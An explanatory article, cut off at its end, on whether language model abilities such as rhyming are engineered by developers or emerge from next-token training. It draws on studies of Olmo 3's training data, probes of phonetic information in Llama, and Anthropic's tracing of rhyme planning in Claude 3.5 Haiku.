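# Are language model capabilities engineered, or do they arise from next-token training?

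## What developers write and what training supplies

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models: software picks a likely continuation, adds it to the text and repeats. Models of this kind rhyme, translate, play chess and solve mathematics problems. Each of these is a capability, something a model can do reliably when suitably prompted. A capability is engineered if a developer made a choice aimed at it, whether in code, data, rewards or instructions. It emerges if it arises from training without any such choice. (Some researchers use "emergent" more narrowly, for abilities that appear only in larger models.)

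### Tokens and the next-token objective

Language models read and write tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. Before training, developers build a separate program called a tokenizer, which cuts text into these units. The most common method is byte-pair encoding, according to *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025). It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that is most frequent in a sample of text. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), "t" and "a" are the most common pair and become "ta", then "ta" and "l" become "tal". After enough merges, the most common words are single tokens, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical introduction. Rarer words stay in pieces. The model receives only an identifying number for each token, with no information about its spelling or sound, which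 matters for rhyme.

Next-token training, or pretraining, adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a large body of text. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, uses the example "I like my coffee with cream and", where a good model gives "sugar" a high probability. The penalty that training reduces, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token. With natural logarithms, a model that gives "sugar" a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of 0.69, and a model that gives it 0.01 incurs 4.6. Over a text of $N$ tokens the average loss is

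$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with those weights gives to token $x_t$ after the tokens before it. The formula has no term for grammar, truth or rhyme. They affect the loss only where they make the next token easier to predict.

### How gradient descent changes the weights

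The weights start as random numbers. The training program runs the model on a batch of text, computes the loss, and works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that loss, and how steeply. This list of slopes is the gradient. The program then moves each weight a little way downhill:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Large training runs use refinements of this rule, but the principle is the same.

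The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the correct next token is "sugar" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2. The gradient then points towards a higher score for "sugar", in proportion to the 0.8 it lacks, and a lower score for every other token, in proportion to the probability the model gave it. The calculation continues backwards through the model to all the weights that contributed to those scores. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained a model with seven billion weights on batches of about four million tokens, which works out at about 1.4 million such steps.

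Language models learn simple regularities first. Trott describes work by Tyler Chang and colleagues, who compared small models at successive points in training with counts of word sequences. Around step 1,000, the models' predictions most resembled the frequencies of single tokens. They then came closest to counts of two-token sequences, followed by three, four and five. Early in training, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to give a high probability to words like "the", and using longer contexts becomes useful later.

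A language model's code describes arithmetic. It turns each token into a list of numbers, combines that list with those of earlier tokens, multiplies by weights, repeats this through a stack of layers (32 in the smaller Olmo 3), and converts the result into probabilities. The code contains no rules of rhyme or chess, and with random weights it produces gibberish. The ability to produce a legal chess move comes from the weights, which are set by gradient descent. But developers choose the training text, which can spell out the rules, as a chess manual or a rhyming dictionary does. So the absence of a rule from the code doesn't show whether anyone aimed at the capability.

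### Olmo 3 from web pages to assistant

The Allen Institute for AI published Olmo 3's training text, code, intermediate versions and final weights. *OLMo* (2024) lists similar material for the institute's first model, including more than 500 saved versions of the weights and tools for seeing which text went into each training step. Most developers release much less, so Olmo 3 is good evidence of what developers can aim at but weaker evidence of what any other company did.

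Most of its text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents. Automatic filters removed spam, adult sites, pages of unsuitable length and anything without English text, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates cut that to 9.7 billion. One classifier then sorted the pages into 24 topics and another scored their quality. The team had trained the quality classifier with chatbot conversations and question-and-answer text as good examples and ordinary web text as bad ones, so a high score meant, roughly, that a page resembled the kind of text an assistant produces.

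To set the proportions, the team trained many tiny models, of 30 million weights each, on different mixtures, tested them on benchmark tasks, and fitted a formula that predicted the scores of any other mixture. The chosen mixture contained far more science, mathematics and software text than the web does. When the team weighted the tests towards mathematics, coding or question answering, the procedure produced a mixture that favoured that ability. This was engineering, and it happened before the main training run began. It was also selective, since the tests fell into clusters for science, general knowledge, question answering, mathematics and code, with none for verse or chess.

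The smaller model was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens. Midtraining, a shorter stage on selected text, added 100 billion. The objective was still to predict the next token, but the mix of text was different. About a fifth was mathematics, a fifth was code, and a third was better-quality web pages and academic documents. The rest was question-and-answer pairs, instructions and written-out reasoning. Other models had generated much of the new text. For one collection, the team had 100 similar problems generated from each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a standard benchmark.

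The smaller model's average mathematics score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during this stage, on less than two per cent of the tokens. Most of the gain came from the selected text, not from extra training alone. Ettinger and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes an ingredient to find out what it contributed. They replaced the mathematics, code and reasoning text in the midtraining mixture with more web, question-and-answer and instruction text. The model then scored only 27.5 in mathematics, against 57.3 with the final mixture in the same comparison. It is harder to judge how far the gain extends beyond problems that look like the benchmark's, because some of the text was made to imitate MATH. The team searched the midtraining text for copies of test questions and removed them.

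A base model has had only next-token training, but its developers may still have aimed for a capability it shows, through their choice of midtraining text. For example, about 14 per cent of Olmo 3 Base's midtraining text consisted of step-by-step reasoning and instructions with answers, which the team included to prepare the model for later stages.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering, Ettinger and colleagues used three steps:

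1. They trained the model on about 2.3 million prompts with finished answers, most of which came from other models.
2. They gave it pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from a strong model and one from a weak model, and adjusted the weights to favour the stronger answer.
3. They applied reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and those that score well become more likely.

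The scoring in the last step was mostly automatic. A program compared mathematical answers with a reference solution, ran code against test cases, and checked whether a response obeyed constraints stated in the prompt. For open-ended chat, another language model gave a mark between 0 and 1. The model answers each prompt several times, and answer $i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

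where $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar{r}$ the average for that prompt. If two answers out of eight are correct, and a correct answer earns 1, each correct answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training raises the probability of tokens in the first group and lowers it in the second. On IFBench, a test of constraints that the team had kept out of training, the smaller reasoning model scored 30.0 after the first step, 28.3 after the second and 41.6 after the third. The rewards had evidently taught something more general than the particular constraints they covered.

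*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 45 billion tokens in post-training for the whole Olmo 3 family, less than one per cent of the pretraining total. A small amount of training data can still have a large effect, as the mathematics scores after midtraining show, so the ratio is a poor measure of how much each stage contributes to a given capability.

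Developers can still shape a model's behaviour after training without changing its weights. One way is through a system prompt, which is text that the operator places before the user's first message. According to *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* in The New Atlantis, Anthropic's system prompt for Claude 3 began "The assistant is Claude, created by Anthropic". Ettinger and colleagues used Olmo 3's system prompt to describe tools, including web search. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, outside software carries it out, and the result goes back into the text that the model continues.

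### Four ways of aiming at a capability

Developers of a model like Olmo 3 can therefore aim at a capability in four places.

- *Code and tokenizer*: the design of the network and of the program that cuts up its text. Example: the Olmo team added special tokens to the vocabulary to mark tool calls.
- *Training text*: what goes into pretraining and midtraining, in what proportions. Example: the team rearranged half the files in one code collection so that the model would learn to supply a missing middle.
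- *Examples and rewards*: the answers, comparisons and scores of post-training. Example: to discourage long-winded replies, the team dropped chat comparisons in which the two answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens.
- *Instructions and tools at run time*: what the operator supplies while the model is in use. Example: a system prompt describes a search engine, and the model can then look up a fact that its weights do not contain.

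The training stages overlap somewhat. Olmo 3's midtraining, for example, included instruction examples that its developers had first collected for post-training. The origin of a capability depends on whether somebody chose the training material with that capability in mind.

### The sentiment unit of 2017

An older and much smaller model shows how one capability can combine a deliberate choice with an unplanned result. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network at OpenAI on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict text one byte at a time. In English, a byte is roughly one character. The network had 4,096 internal units, each holding a number that changed as the network processed the text, and training took about a month on four graphics processors.

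The researchers then fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information out of a model's internal activity, to detect whether a review was favourable. Nearly all of that information was in a single unit. A threshold on that unit's value sorted film reviews from the website IMDB into positive and negative with 92.30 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.88 per cent using all 4,096 units.

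A probe shows that information is present, but not whether the model uses it. So Radford and colleagues also held the unit at a fixed value while the model generated text, a method researchers now call steering. With the unit at +1, the model wrote favourable reviews, and at −1 it wrote unfavourable ones, though these included a few cheerful sentences. This is good evidence that the unit influenced what the model wrote.

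The paper gives a more mixed account than The New Atlantis, which presents the result as pure surprise and says Radford "unintentionally" built a sentiment analyser he had not designed. Radford and his colleagues chose Amazon reviews because they were "interested in high-quality sentiment representations" and wanted a corpus close to their task. In the terms above, they aimed at sentiment through the training text. They did not change the next-byte objective, supply sentiment labels during that training, or set a unit aside for sentiment. They used labels only afterwards, to read the information out.

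The form therefore emerged in training, as one unit that tracked sentiment and could be set by hand. Radford and colleagues left the reason open. Sentiment probably helps to predict the next characters of a review, since angry and happy customers choose different words, and they suggested that the arithmetic of this type of network may favour storing such a feature in a single unit. They were more definite that the training text mattered. The same model did poorly at judging how closely image captions were related in meaning, and they thought it unrealistic to expect a model trained on novels to preserve the exact sentiment of a product review. An earlier system trained on books had scored lower on film reviews, 77.3 per cent against 86.9, but it also had a different training objective, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the text.

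## How a model trained on text learns which words rhyme

Two words rhyme perfectly when they share their stressed vowel and every sound after it, as "night" and "kite" do. A language model that works only with text has no access to those sounds. For years, developers of poetry programs solved this problem by supplying the rhymes themselves, so the rhyming in those programs was engineered.

### Programs with a rhyme rule

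Belouadi and Eger (2022), in *ByGPT5*, describe several of these programs. Deep-speare, a sonnet generator from 2018, worked in three steps:

1. A language model wrote several candidate lines backwards, starting from the last word.
2. A second model checked the endings, and the program kept drawing new candidates until it had a rhyme.
3. A third model ranked the candidates by how well they kept to iambic pentameter, the usual rhythm of an English sonnet.

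Several programs wrote backwards. A language model normally writes from left to right, and by the time it reaches the end of a line, the earlier words may leave no rhyme that makes sense. Starting with the rhyme word avoids the problem. (Some large language models avoid it by choosing a rhyme in advance.)

Other programs relied on pronunciation dictionaries, which list the sounds of each word. One system from 2019 trained two networks against each other, one to write poems and the other to distinguish them from human ones. The first network learned to rhyme to some extent, but its developers still used a dictionary to filter out the failures.

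A rule can produce a word that rhymes but is a poor choice. *Rhyming is hard*, a 2020 post on the blog AI Weirdness, gives examples from a lyric generator that Mark Riedl built at Georgia Tech. The program matched the syllable count and rhyme scheme of a given song, and scored possible rhyme words by their similarity to a phrase from the user. In a song about a mighty pudding god, it rhymed "this" with "Alusuisse", the name of a defunct Swiss chemical company, rather than with "bliss", "dismiss" or "Chris".

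### ByGPT5, a small model trained on verse

Belouadi and Eger wanted a model that could rhyme without a dictionary, a filter or a separate checking step. They suspected that earlier attempts had failed because the models were trained on too little verse and because their tokens hid the letters. So their model, ByGPT5, reads and writes single bytes, like OpenAI's 2017 sentiment model.

The researchers took part of an existing byte-level model and trained it on web text to predict the next byte. They then trained it on about 660,000 four-line passages of English verse, with a separate model for German. Classifiers trained on human-labelled poems marked each passage's rhyme scheme and metre, and a formula measured its alliteration. The researchers put these labels before each passage during training, so a user could later ask for an ABBA poem by supplying the label.

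ByGPT5 scored 5 to 20 per cent higher on rhyme than GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which had the same verse training but used ordinary tokens. The scores came from the same classifier that had labelled the training verse, so a model could score well by learning the classifier's habits. The human ratings are more convincing. Four people compared English poems without the classifier, and ranked human rhymes first, ByGPT5 a close second and GPT-2 near the bottom. GPT-2 produced many imperfect rhymes, which the classifier could not distinguish from good ones.

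The amount of verse mattered too. When Belouadi and Eger cut the number of English passages to 33,000, rhyme scores fell by 15 to 40 per cent, and the byte-level models lost most of their advantage.

ByGPT5's ability to rhyme is partly engineered and partly learned. Its developers chose the tokenizer, training text and labels with rhyme in mind, but they wrote no rule about which words rhyme, so the model had to learn that from the verse.

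### Spelling, tokens and the failures of GPT-2 and GPT-3

English spelling is a poor guide to rhyme. An AI Weirdness post points out that "throw" rhymes with "dough" and not with "brow", which a model that knows only written English has to learn without hearing the words. The post also reports that GPT-2 failed almost every time it was given a rhyme to complete.

Tokens make rhyme harder to learn because a token's number doesn't indicate how it sounds. If "throw" is token 4,100 and "dough" is token 27,350, nothing in those numbers shows that the words rhyme. The same is true of "night" and "light", even though they share four letters. A longer word may be split into tokens that cut across its syllables. The model has to learn the sound of every token from the contexts in which it appears.

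GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and far better at parody and pastiche, but its rhyming improved much less. Some early users blamed the tokenizer, arguing that it erased the evidence of how words sound, so GPT-3 could only memorise common rhyming pairs one by one. They noticed that GPT-3 did better at anagrams when the letters were separated by spaces, and at arithmetic when the numbers had commas. On this view, no prompt would make GPT-3 rhyme fluently, and larger models of the same design would bring only small gains. But writing a prompt's words in a phonetic alphabet, which should have restored the missing sounds, had already failed to improve rhyming by a similar amount.

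### How well later models rhyme

Later models still used subword tokens but were much better at rhyming. Jang, Ahn and Shin (2025), in *P-CoT*, asked twelve models for words that rhyme with a given word, and measured the share of answers that appeared in a reference list. They also tried a prompt containing dialogues in which a teacher defines rhyme and leads a student through examples. The table shows the percentages for four of the models, with and without three such dialogues.

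| | Common words | Rare words | Common words, with lesson | Rare words, with lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 60.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.4 | 38.2 | 83.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7 | 17.5 | 55.5 | 33.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.8 | 12.0 | 71.6 | 30.2 |
| People | 86.4 | 60.4 | | |

With the lesson, GPT-4o nearly matched the human score. Three examples without the dialogue raised the score of Mistral 7B, a small model, only to 28.5 on common words, less than the lesson did. Three short dialogues cannot supply the sounds of two hundred other words, so Mistral 7B must already have had much of that information but had not been using it.

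Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and the best models of late 2026 are several generations newer, so the scores are best read as a minimum for English. Other languages can be much harder. In *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026), a study of Modern Greek, Claude 4.5 scored highest at identifying types of rhyme, with 53.8 per cent. Models writing Greek verse unaided produced valid poems less than 4 per cent of the time, and adding a rule-based phonological engine raised this to 73.1 per cent.

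Models also seem to be worse at finding rhymes than at making them. *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (Plecháč, Šeļa and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 by giving them whole poems and asking for every rhyme at the ends of lines. A perfect score was 1, and both missed and false rhymes lowered it. Two human experts agreed with each other at 0.88 on the English poems, while the models scored between 0.57 and 0.67. The models missed "praise" and "days", whose endings are spelled differently, and wrongly grouped "she", "blue", "glide" and "alone", which all end in "e". Part of the gap may come from the task, since the models had one worked example and had to sort a whole poem into lists. But the errors look like the result of going by spelling, and Plecháč and colleagues attribute them to the lack of any phonetic representation.

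That explanation is too strong, because researchers have since found phonetic information inside several models.

### What a rhyme is worth to the loss

Knowing which words rhyme can make the next token much easier to predict. Suppose the last word of a line has to rhyme with "night", and the sense of the line leaves 1,000 equally likely words, 20 of which rhyme. A model that knows nothing about rhyme gives each of the 1,000 words a probability of 1/1,000, so its loss on the last word is ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). A model that knows the poem rhymes, and knows which 20 words rhyme with "night", gives each of them a probability of 1/20. Its loss is ln 20, or 3.00 nats, which is 3.91 nats less.

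The model doesn't have to be certain. Let $w$ be the weight that it puts on the line rhyming, and let it spread the rest evenly over all 1,000 words. A rhyming word then has the probability

$$p = \frac{w}{20} + \frac{1-w}{1000}$$

With $w = 0.5$, the loss on a rhyming word is 3.67, which is most of the possible reduction. If the word turns out not to rhyme, the loss is 7.60, higher than if the model knew nothing about rhyme. With $w = 0.9$, the loss is 3.10 if the word rhymes and 9.21 if it doesn't. So training also rewards a model for recognising whether a poem rhymes and which lines should rhyme with each other.

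Rhyme words are rare in ordinary text. If they make up one token in 10,000, learning which words rhyme lowers the average loss by only about 0.0004 nats, whereas grammar helps predict almost every token. This may be why models learned to rhyme late and GPT-2 was so bad at it.

Knowing which words rhyme reduces the model's prediction error by the same amount however it stores that knowledge. It could store rhyming pairs, as GPT-3's critics supposed, but 200 words with the same ending make 19,900 pairs, many of which will never occur in the training text. It could instead store the sound of each word, which takes 200 entries and also covers pairs that no poet has used.

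### Texts that carry the sounds of words

Rhymed verse contains strong evidence of which words rhyme. Plecháč and colleagues compared the language models with RhymeTagger, a much simpler program that finds rhymes without labelled examples. It looks for pairs of words that occur together at line ends more often than expected by chance, then learns which combinations of sounds those pairs share. In English it scored 0.86, close to the human level, and 1,000 lines of training verse were enough. For Russian, it needed about 200,000 lines, probably because the language's many word endings allow so many rhymes that any one pair seldom recurs.

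RhymeTagger works from phonetic transcriptions of the lines, an advantage a language model lacks, so the 1,000 lines can't be used to estimate how much verse a language model needs. But the result shows that repetition at line ends is enough to pick out the rhymes.

Song lyrics carry the same signal. More direct evidence comes from rhyming dictionaries, which group words by sound, and from the phonetic spellings in many ordinary dictionaries. Puns and misspellings such as "nite" give hints, and so does plain prose, because English puts "an" before a vowel sound and "a" before a consonant sound. "An hour" shows that the h is silent, and "a university" shows that the word starts with a y sound.

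How much each kind of text contributes to a general-purpose model's knowledge of rhyme is still unclear. This matters to whether the ability was engineered, because a model that learned from rhyming dictionaries had lists that people compiled to show which words rhyme, even if no developer chose those pages for their rhymes. The Olmo 3 team, for example, tuned its mixture of training text using tests that did not cover verse.

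### Phonetic information inside Llama 3.2

McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, looked for information about speech sounds inside Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They began with its embeddings, which represent each token entering the model as a list of 2,048 numbers. They trained a probe to predict which of 44 English phonemes, or speech sounds, a word contains. It was correct for about 96 per cent of single-token words. The same kind of probe was correct for 42 per cent when trained on random embeddings, so most of the information came from the model.

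The probe also gave them a direction in the embedding space for each phoneme, and they used these directions to change a word's vowel. They asked the model for words that rhyme with "leet" and altered the embedding of "leet" as follows:

$$E \leftarrow E + c\,(\mu - \xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is the direction for the vowel in "leet", $\mu$ is the direction for the vowel in "let", and $c$ sets the strength of the change. As $c$ increased, the model's answers tended to switch from words with the first vowel to words with the second. So the model uses this vowel information when it rhymes.

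McLaughlin and colleagues next looked for the parts of the model that carry the sound from the target word to the answer. The most likely candidates were attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to the current position. They ran the model on pairs of prompts. For example, it answered "keen" when asked for a rhyme with "clean", and "back" when asked for a rhyme with "track". They then transferred the activity of one component at a time between the two runs and measured how far this moved the prediction from one answer towards the other. On a scale where 1 is a complete switch, head 13 in layer 12 scored 0.48. The next best component scored 0.19, and the average was 0.002.

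This head attends to the target word when the model has to answer. Translated back into tokens, its output consists of pieces that sound like the target, some of them in other scripts. For "plush" they included an Arabic "sh", and for "clean" a Hindi "een". Spelling and sound overlap in English, so the probe could also recover many phonemes from an embedding that recorded only letters. The matches in other scripts are harder to explain by spelling, because those scripts share no letters with English.

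Two other heads had almost the same attention pattern. When the researchers disabled all three, the model could no longer give a rhyme as a single token. Instead, it answered in two tokens, such as "l" and then "ush" for "plush". Only some of these answers rhymed. The model kept its original ability when any one of the three heads was left on. The heads are therefore redundant, and the model has another, less reliable way to produce a rhyme, which may work by copying the end of the word.

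McLaughlin and colleagues also mapped the vowels, using the main head's output for 5,742 words. The map partly resembles the phoneticians' chart, which arranges vowels by tongue position. Vowels made at the front of the mouth are on one side and those made at the back are on the other, with a few out of place. Llama must have learned this arrangement from the text it was trained on.

The study tests one small model, mostly on one prompt. The model had also been post-trained, so the experiments cannot show at which stage of training it learned the sounds.

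### What the tokenizer costs

Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, tested whether a probe could tell from a model's internal activity if two words rhyme. They used 200 rhyming pairs and 200 non-rhyming pairs, leaving out rhymes whose last three letters matched, such as "procrastination" and "verification". The probe scored about 50 per cent when given random numbers instead of a model's activity, 66.2 per cent with GPT-2, and 79.8 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B.

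With slashes between the letters, so that the model received "b/o/y" instead of "boy", the best score rose to 85.1 for Llama 3.1 and 79.1 for GPT-2. GPT-Neo, an open 2.7-billion-weight imitation of GPT-3, rose from 72.4 to 83.9.

Some of the probe's accuracy probably came from clues in the second word alone about which list a pair came from. At the input layer a model has not yet combined any tokens, so the activity at the last token contains nothing about the first word, yet the probe already scored 72.5 per cent there for Llama 3.1 with normal spelling. The slashed version gives clearer evidence, at least for Llama. The score rose from 56.3 per cent at the input layer, where the probe had only the final letter, to 85.1 per cent a fifth of the way through the layers. By then the model had evidently combined the letters and derived some information about their sound.

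GPT-Neo is a base model, and its score with slashes rose from 73.2 at the input to 83.9 in the middle layers. So next-token training can produce some knowledge of rhyme without any examples or rewards from post-training.

Early critics of GPT-3's tokenizer were right that it makes it harder for a model to learn how words sound, but they underestimated how much a model could learn anyway. Liao and Shi also found poorer phonological information where token boundaries matched syllable boundaries less closely. Developers can deliberately undo some of this harm. When Liao and Shi trained models further on questions and answers with phonetic transcriptions added, the models improved at three sound-related tasks and lost about one per cent on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

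### Tones and naming errors

Chinese is a harder test, because most characters give little or no indication of their sound. A Mandarin syllable has a final such as "ao", usually an initial consonant before it, and a tone, the pitch pattern that distinguishes, for example, *bái* ("white") from *bài* ("bow"). In *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models*, Ji, Hu and Hu (2026) asked models which of two characters sounds exactly like a third. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 98.4 per cent of the time when the wrong answer differed in initial, final and tone, but 72.7 per cent when it differed only in tone. Base models from the Qwen2.5 family scored between 51 and 56 per cent when only the tone differed, where guessing would score 50.

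A probe could nevertheless read tone from the embeddings of these base models. Steering with the direction for an initial or a final altered what the model wrote, but steering with the direction for tone had much less effect, so the model stores tone but makes little use of it. One possible reason is that Chinese names and words in Latin letters usually appear without tone marks, as in "Beijing", so text gives more evidence about consonants and vowels than about pitch. The weakness matters for verse such as *ci*, a classical form with a fixed pattern of tones. *CCiV* (2026) tested 17 models on *ci* and found that keeping to the pattern was one of the main difficulties.

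*Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) found a similar gap between having the information and using it. The models tested were generally better than people at writing out the pronunciation of single characters. But when the researchers replaced each character of a familiar idiom with another of the same sound, people recovered nearly all the idioms and the models did far worse.

In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (November 2026), Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues make the more sweeping claim that models like LLaVA 1.6, which can take images as input, lack phonological encoding entirely. They damaged LLaVA by adding random noise to its weights, then compared its naming of 175 pictures, over about 37 million attempts, with that of 88 people who had lost some of their language after a stroke. For six of eight types of response, the pictures that gave patients trouble also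 tended to give the model trouble, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.50. The correlations for the other two types were 0.11 for real words that sound like the target ("mat" for "cat") and 0.08 for invented words unlike it. Yang and colleagues had predicted these two exceptions on the basis of their claim about phonological encoding.

Their evidence supports the narrower claim that language models lack a step people use in speech. People assemble a word from its sounds before they say it, and damage to that step can turn "cat" into "mat". A language model picks tokens instead, but it can still hold information about sounds and use it when a task requires it, as Llama does when asked for a rhyme.

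### How much of the verse is copied

A sceptic could say that models rhyme because they repeat verse from their training text, and models have certainly memorised a good deal of it. *GhazalBench* (Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) gave models one line of a Shakespeare sonnet and asked for the next, without web access. GPT-5.2 succeeded 92.6 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 96.3 per cent of the time. With couplets by the Persian poet Hafez, their success rates were 44.5 and 3.6 per cent respectively, perhaps because the training text contained fewer copies.

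Two studies found that models copied little of their training verse when writing new poems. Belouadi and Eger counted a poem as copied if it was more than 70 per cent similar to verse in the training data. In English, ByGPT5 copied none of its poems and the larger GPT-2 copied 3.64 per cent. Chen, Gröner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Diversity in Automatic Poetry Generation*, ran the same check on 1,000 poems from each of 36 English and German models and found no copied four-line poems. At most 0.15 per cent of couplets were copied, and between 0.1 and 8.7 per cent of single lines, depending on the model.

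Both studies checked for copying only from the verse used in the final stage of training, so they would miss a line that a model had memorized from its earlier web text. Many of the models in the larger study also rhymed too little to provide evidence about where rhymes come from. ByGPT5 is the better case, since it rhymed almost as well as people and the check found no copying.

Counting copied lines would not reveal whether a model had memorised its rhymes, because it could memorise "night" and "light" as a pair and write new lines around them. In tests by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 22 points lower on rare words than on common ones. This drop does not by itself suggest memorisation, since people scored 26 points lower on the rare words.

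*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) describes a better test, which uses tokens that never appeared in training. The researchers gave these tokens artificial embeddings similar to those of real words, then varied only the component that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from those beginning with a consonant sound. In all three models tested, this strongly shifted the choice between "a" and "an". The models could not have memorised an article for these tokens, so they must have learned something general about sound.

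That experiment concerns the first sound of a word, but rhyme depends on the last sounds. The nearest equivalent for rhyme is the experiment that altered a vowel in Llama 3.2, after which the model began to rhyme "leet" with words that have the vowel of "let". Poets do not normally use such rhymes, so memorised pairs would not explain the change.

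## How a model chooses a rhyme before writing the line

The second line of a couplet has to make sense as well as rhyme with the first. A language model that writes from left to right, unlike Deep-speare, could write most of the line and then pick a word that both fits and rhymes, or it could choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads to it. Choosing the rhyme first looks like planning, which seems odd in a program trained to predict one token at a time.

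### Why next-token training can reward preparation

The training objective scores each token separately, but attention heads carry information forward from earlier tokens. The model's activity at the end of a poem's first line can therefore affect its predictions of both the next token and a rhyme word eight tokens later.

Let $h_s$ be the model's activity at token $s$, and let $\ell_t$ be the loss on token $t$. To work out how a change in $h_s$ would alter the average loss over a text of $N$ tokens, the training program adds up the effects on every later token:

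$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t>s}\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial h_s}$$

The term for $t = s+1$ concerns the next token, and the other terms concern later tokens. If the model gives the rhyme word too low a probability, gradient descent changes both how the model uses its earlier activity and how it produces that activity. Training can therefore strengthen a computation that doesn't help predict the next token, as long as it helps predict a later one.

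This makes preparation possible but not necessary. An attention head can attend to the last word of the first line from any later position, so a model can also work out the rhyme when it reaches the word that must rhyme.

Predicting the rhyme early helps a model predict the words before it, because poets steer their lines towards the rhyme. Suppose that "like" follows "His hunger was" in 30 per cent of lines that end in "rabbit", in 4 per cent of lines that end in "habit", and in 5 per cent of lines overall. A model that doesn't predict the ending gives "like" a probability of 0.05, and its loss if "like" comes next is 3.00. A model that gives "rabbit" and "habit" a probability of 0.5 each as the ending gives "like" a probability of 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.17, and its loss is 1.77. Training on verse therefore rewards a model for predicting rhymes early, even though it is only predicting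 lines that poets have already written.

Pretraining rewards planning less than it would if the model had to continue from its own predictions. Instead, the model always receives the real next token, whatever it predicted. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an accountant", it incurs a loss on that one token, and the text then supplies the "an". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) draws on earlier work to suggest that this practice, known as teacher forcing, reduces the pressure to plan. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning may increase that pressure, because the model then has to continue from its own words.

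### The rabbit couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The first detailed evidence that a large language model chooses rhymes in advance came from Anthropic in March 2025. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected to find that the model chose its rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

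The researchers considered Haiku's neurons too hard to interpret, because a single neuron typically has several unrelated functions. So they trained a replacement model, which uses 30 million features to imitate the neurons, with only a few features active at a time. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a word or a sound, and the researchers labelled them by looking at the texts that activated them most. They could then trace which features had contributed to "rabbit".

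The trace began at "it", the end of the first line, which activated features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et". These activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then contributed to the final word, and also to "like", through features that are active before comparisons.

A trace of this kind describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the activity of Haiku itself:

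- When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku tended to end the line with "habit" and dropped the comparison. One such line was "His hunger was a powerful habit".
- When they also suppressed "habit" and inserted a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem, Haiku became likely to end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it".
- When they made the same change at other tokens, it had no effect on the last word. It worked only at the line break.

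They then inserted "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. Some of the new lines were natural, such as "Upon the meadow's verdant green" after "The silver moon casts its gentle light". Others were strained, including one about a bot named Claude "who tried to be helpful and green".

The 70 per cent figure measures how often the researchers could impose an ending by intervening at the line break, not how often Haiku chooses its own ending there. The suppression of "rabbit" is better evidence of Haiku's own choice because it removed something Haiku had produced by itself, but that experiment covers only one couplet. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the replacement model lacked features for the planned words in the other poems, or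 Haiku sometimes doesn't plan the rhyme in advance.

The method has other limits. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their traces give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they published the successes, which they describe as existence proofs. The replacement model reproduces Haiku's activity imperfectly, and the traces include the differences as error terms that nobody can interpret. The replacement model also takes Haiku's attention patterns as given, so a trace can't explain why a head attends to one token rather than another. This is a serious gap for rhyme, because the model has to retrieve a sound from the previous line. These problems affect the experiments on Haiku's own output less, and those experiments provide most of the evidence.

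### Steering the rhymes of 23 open models

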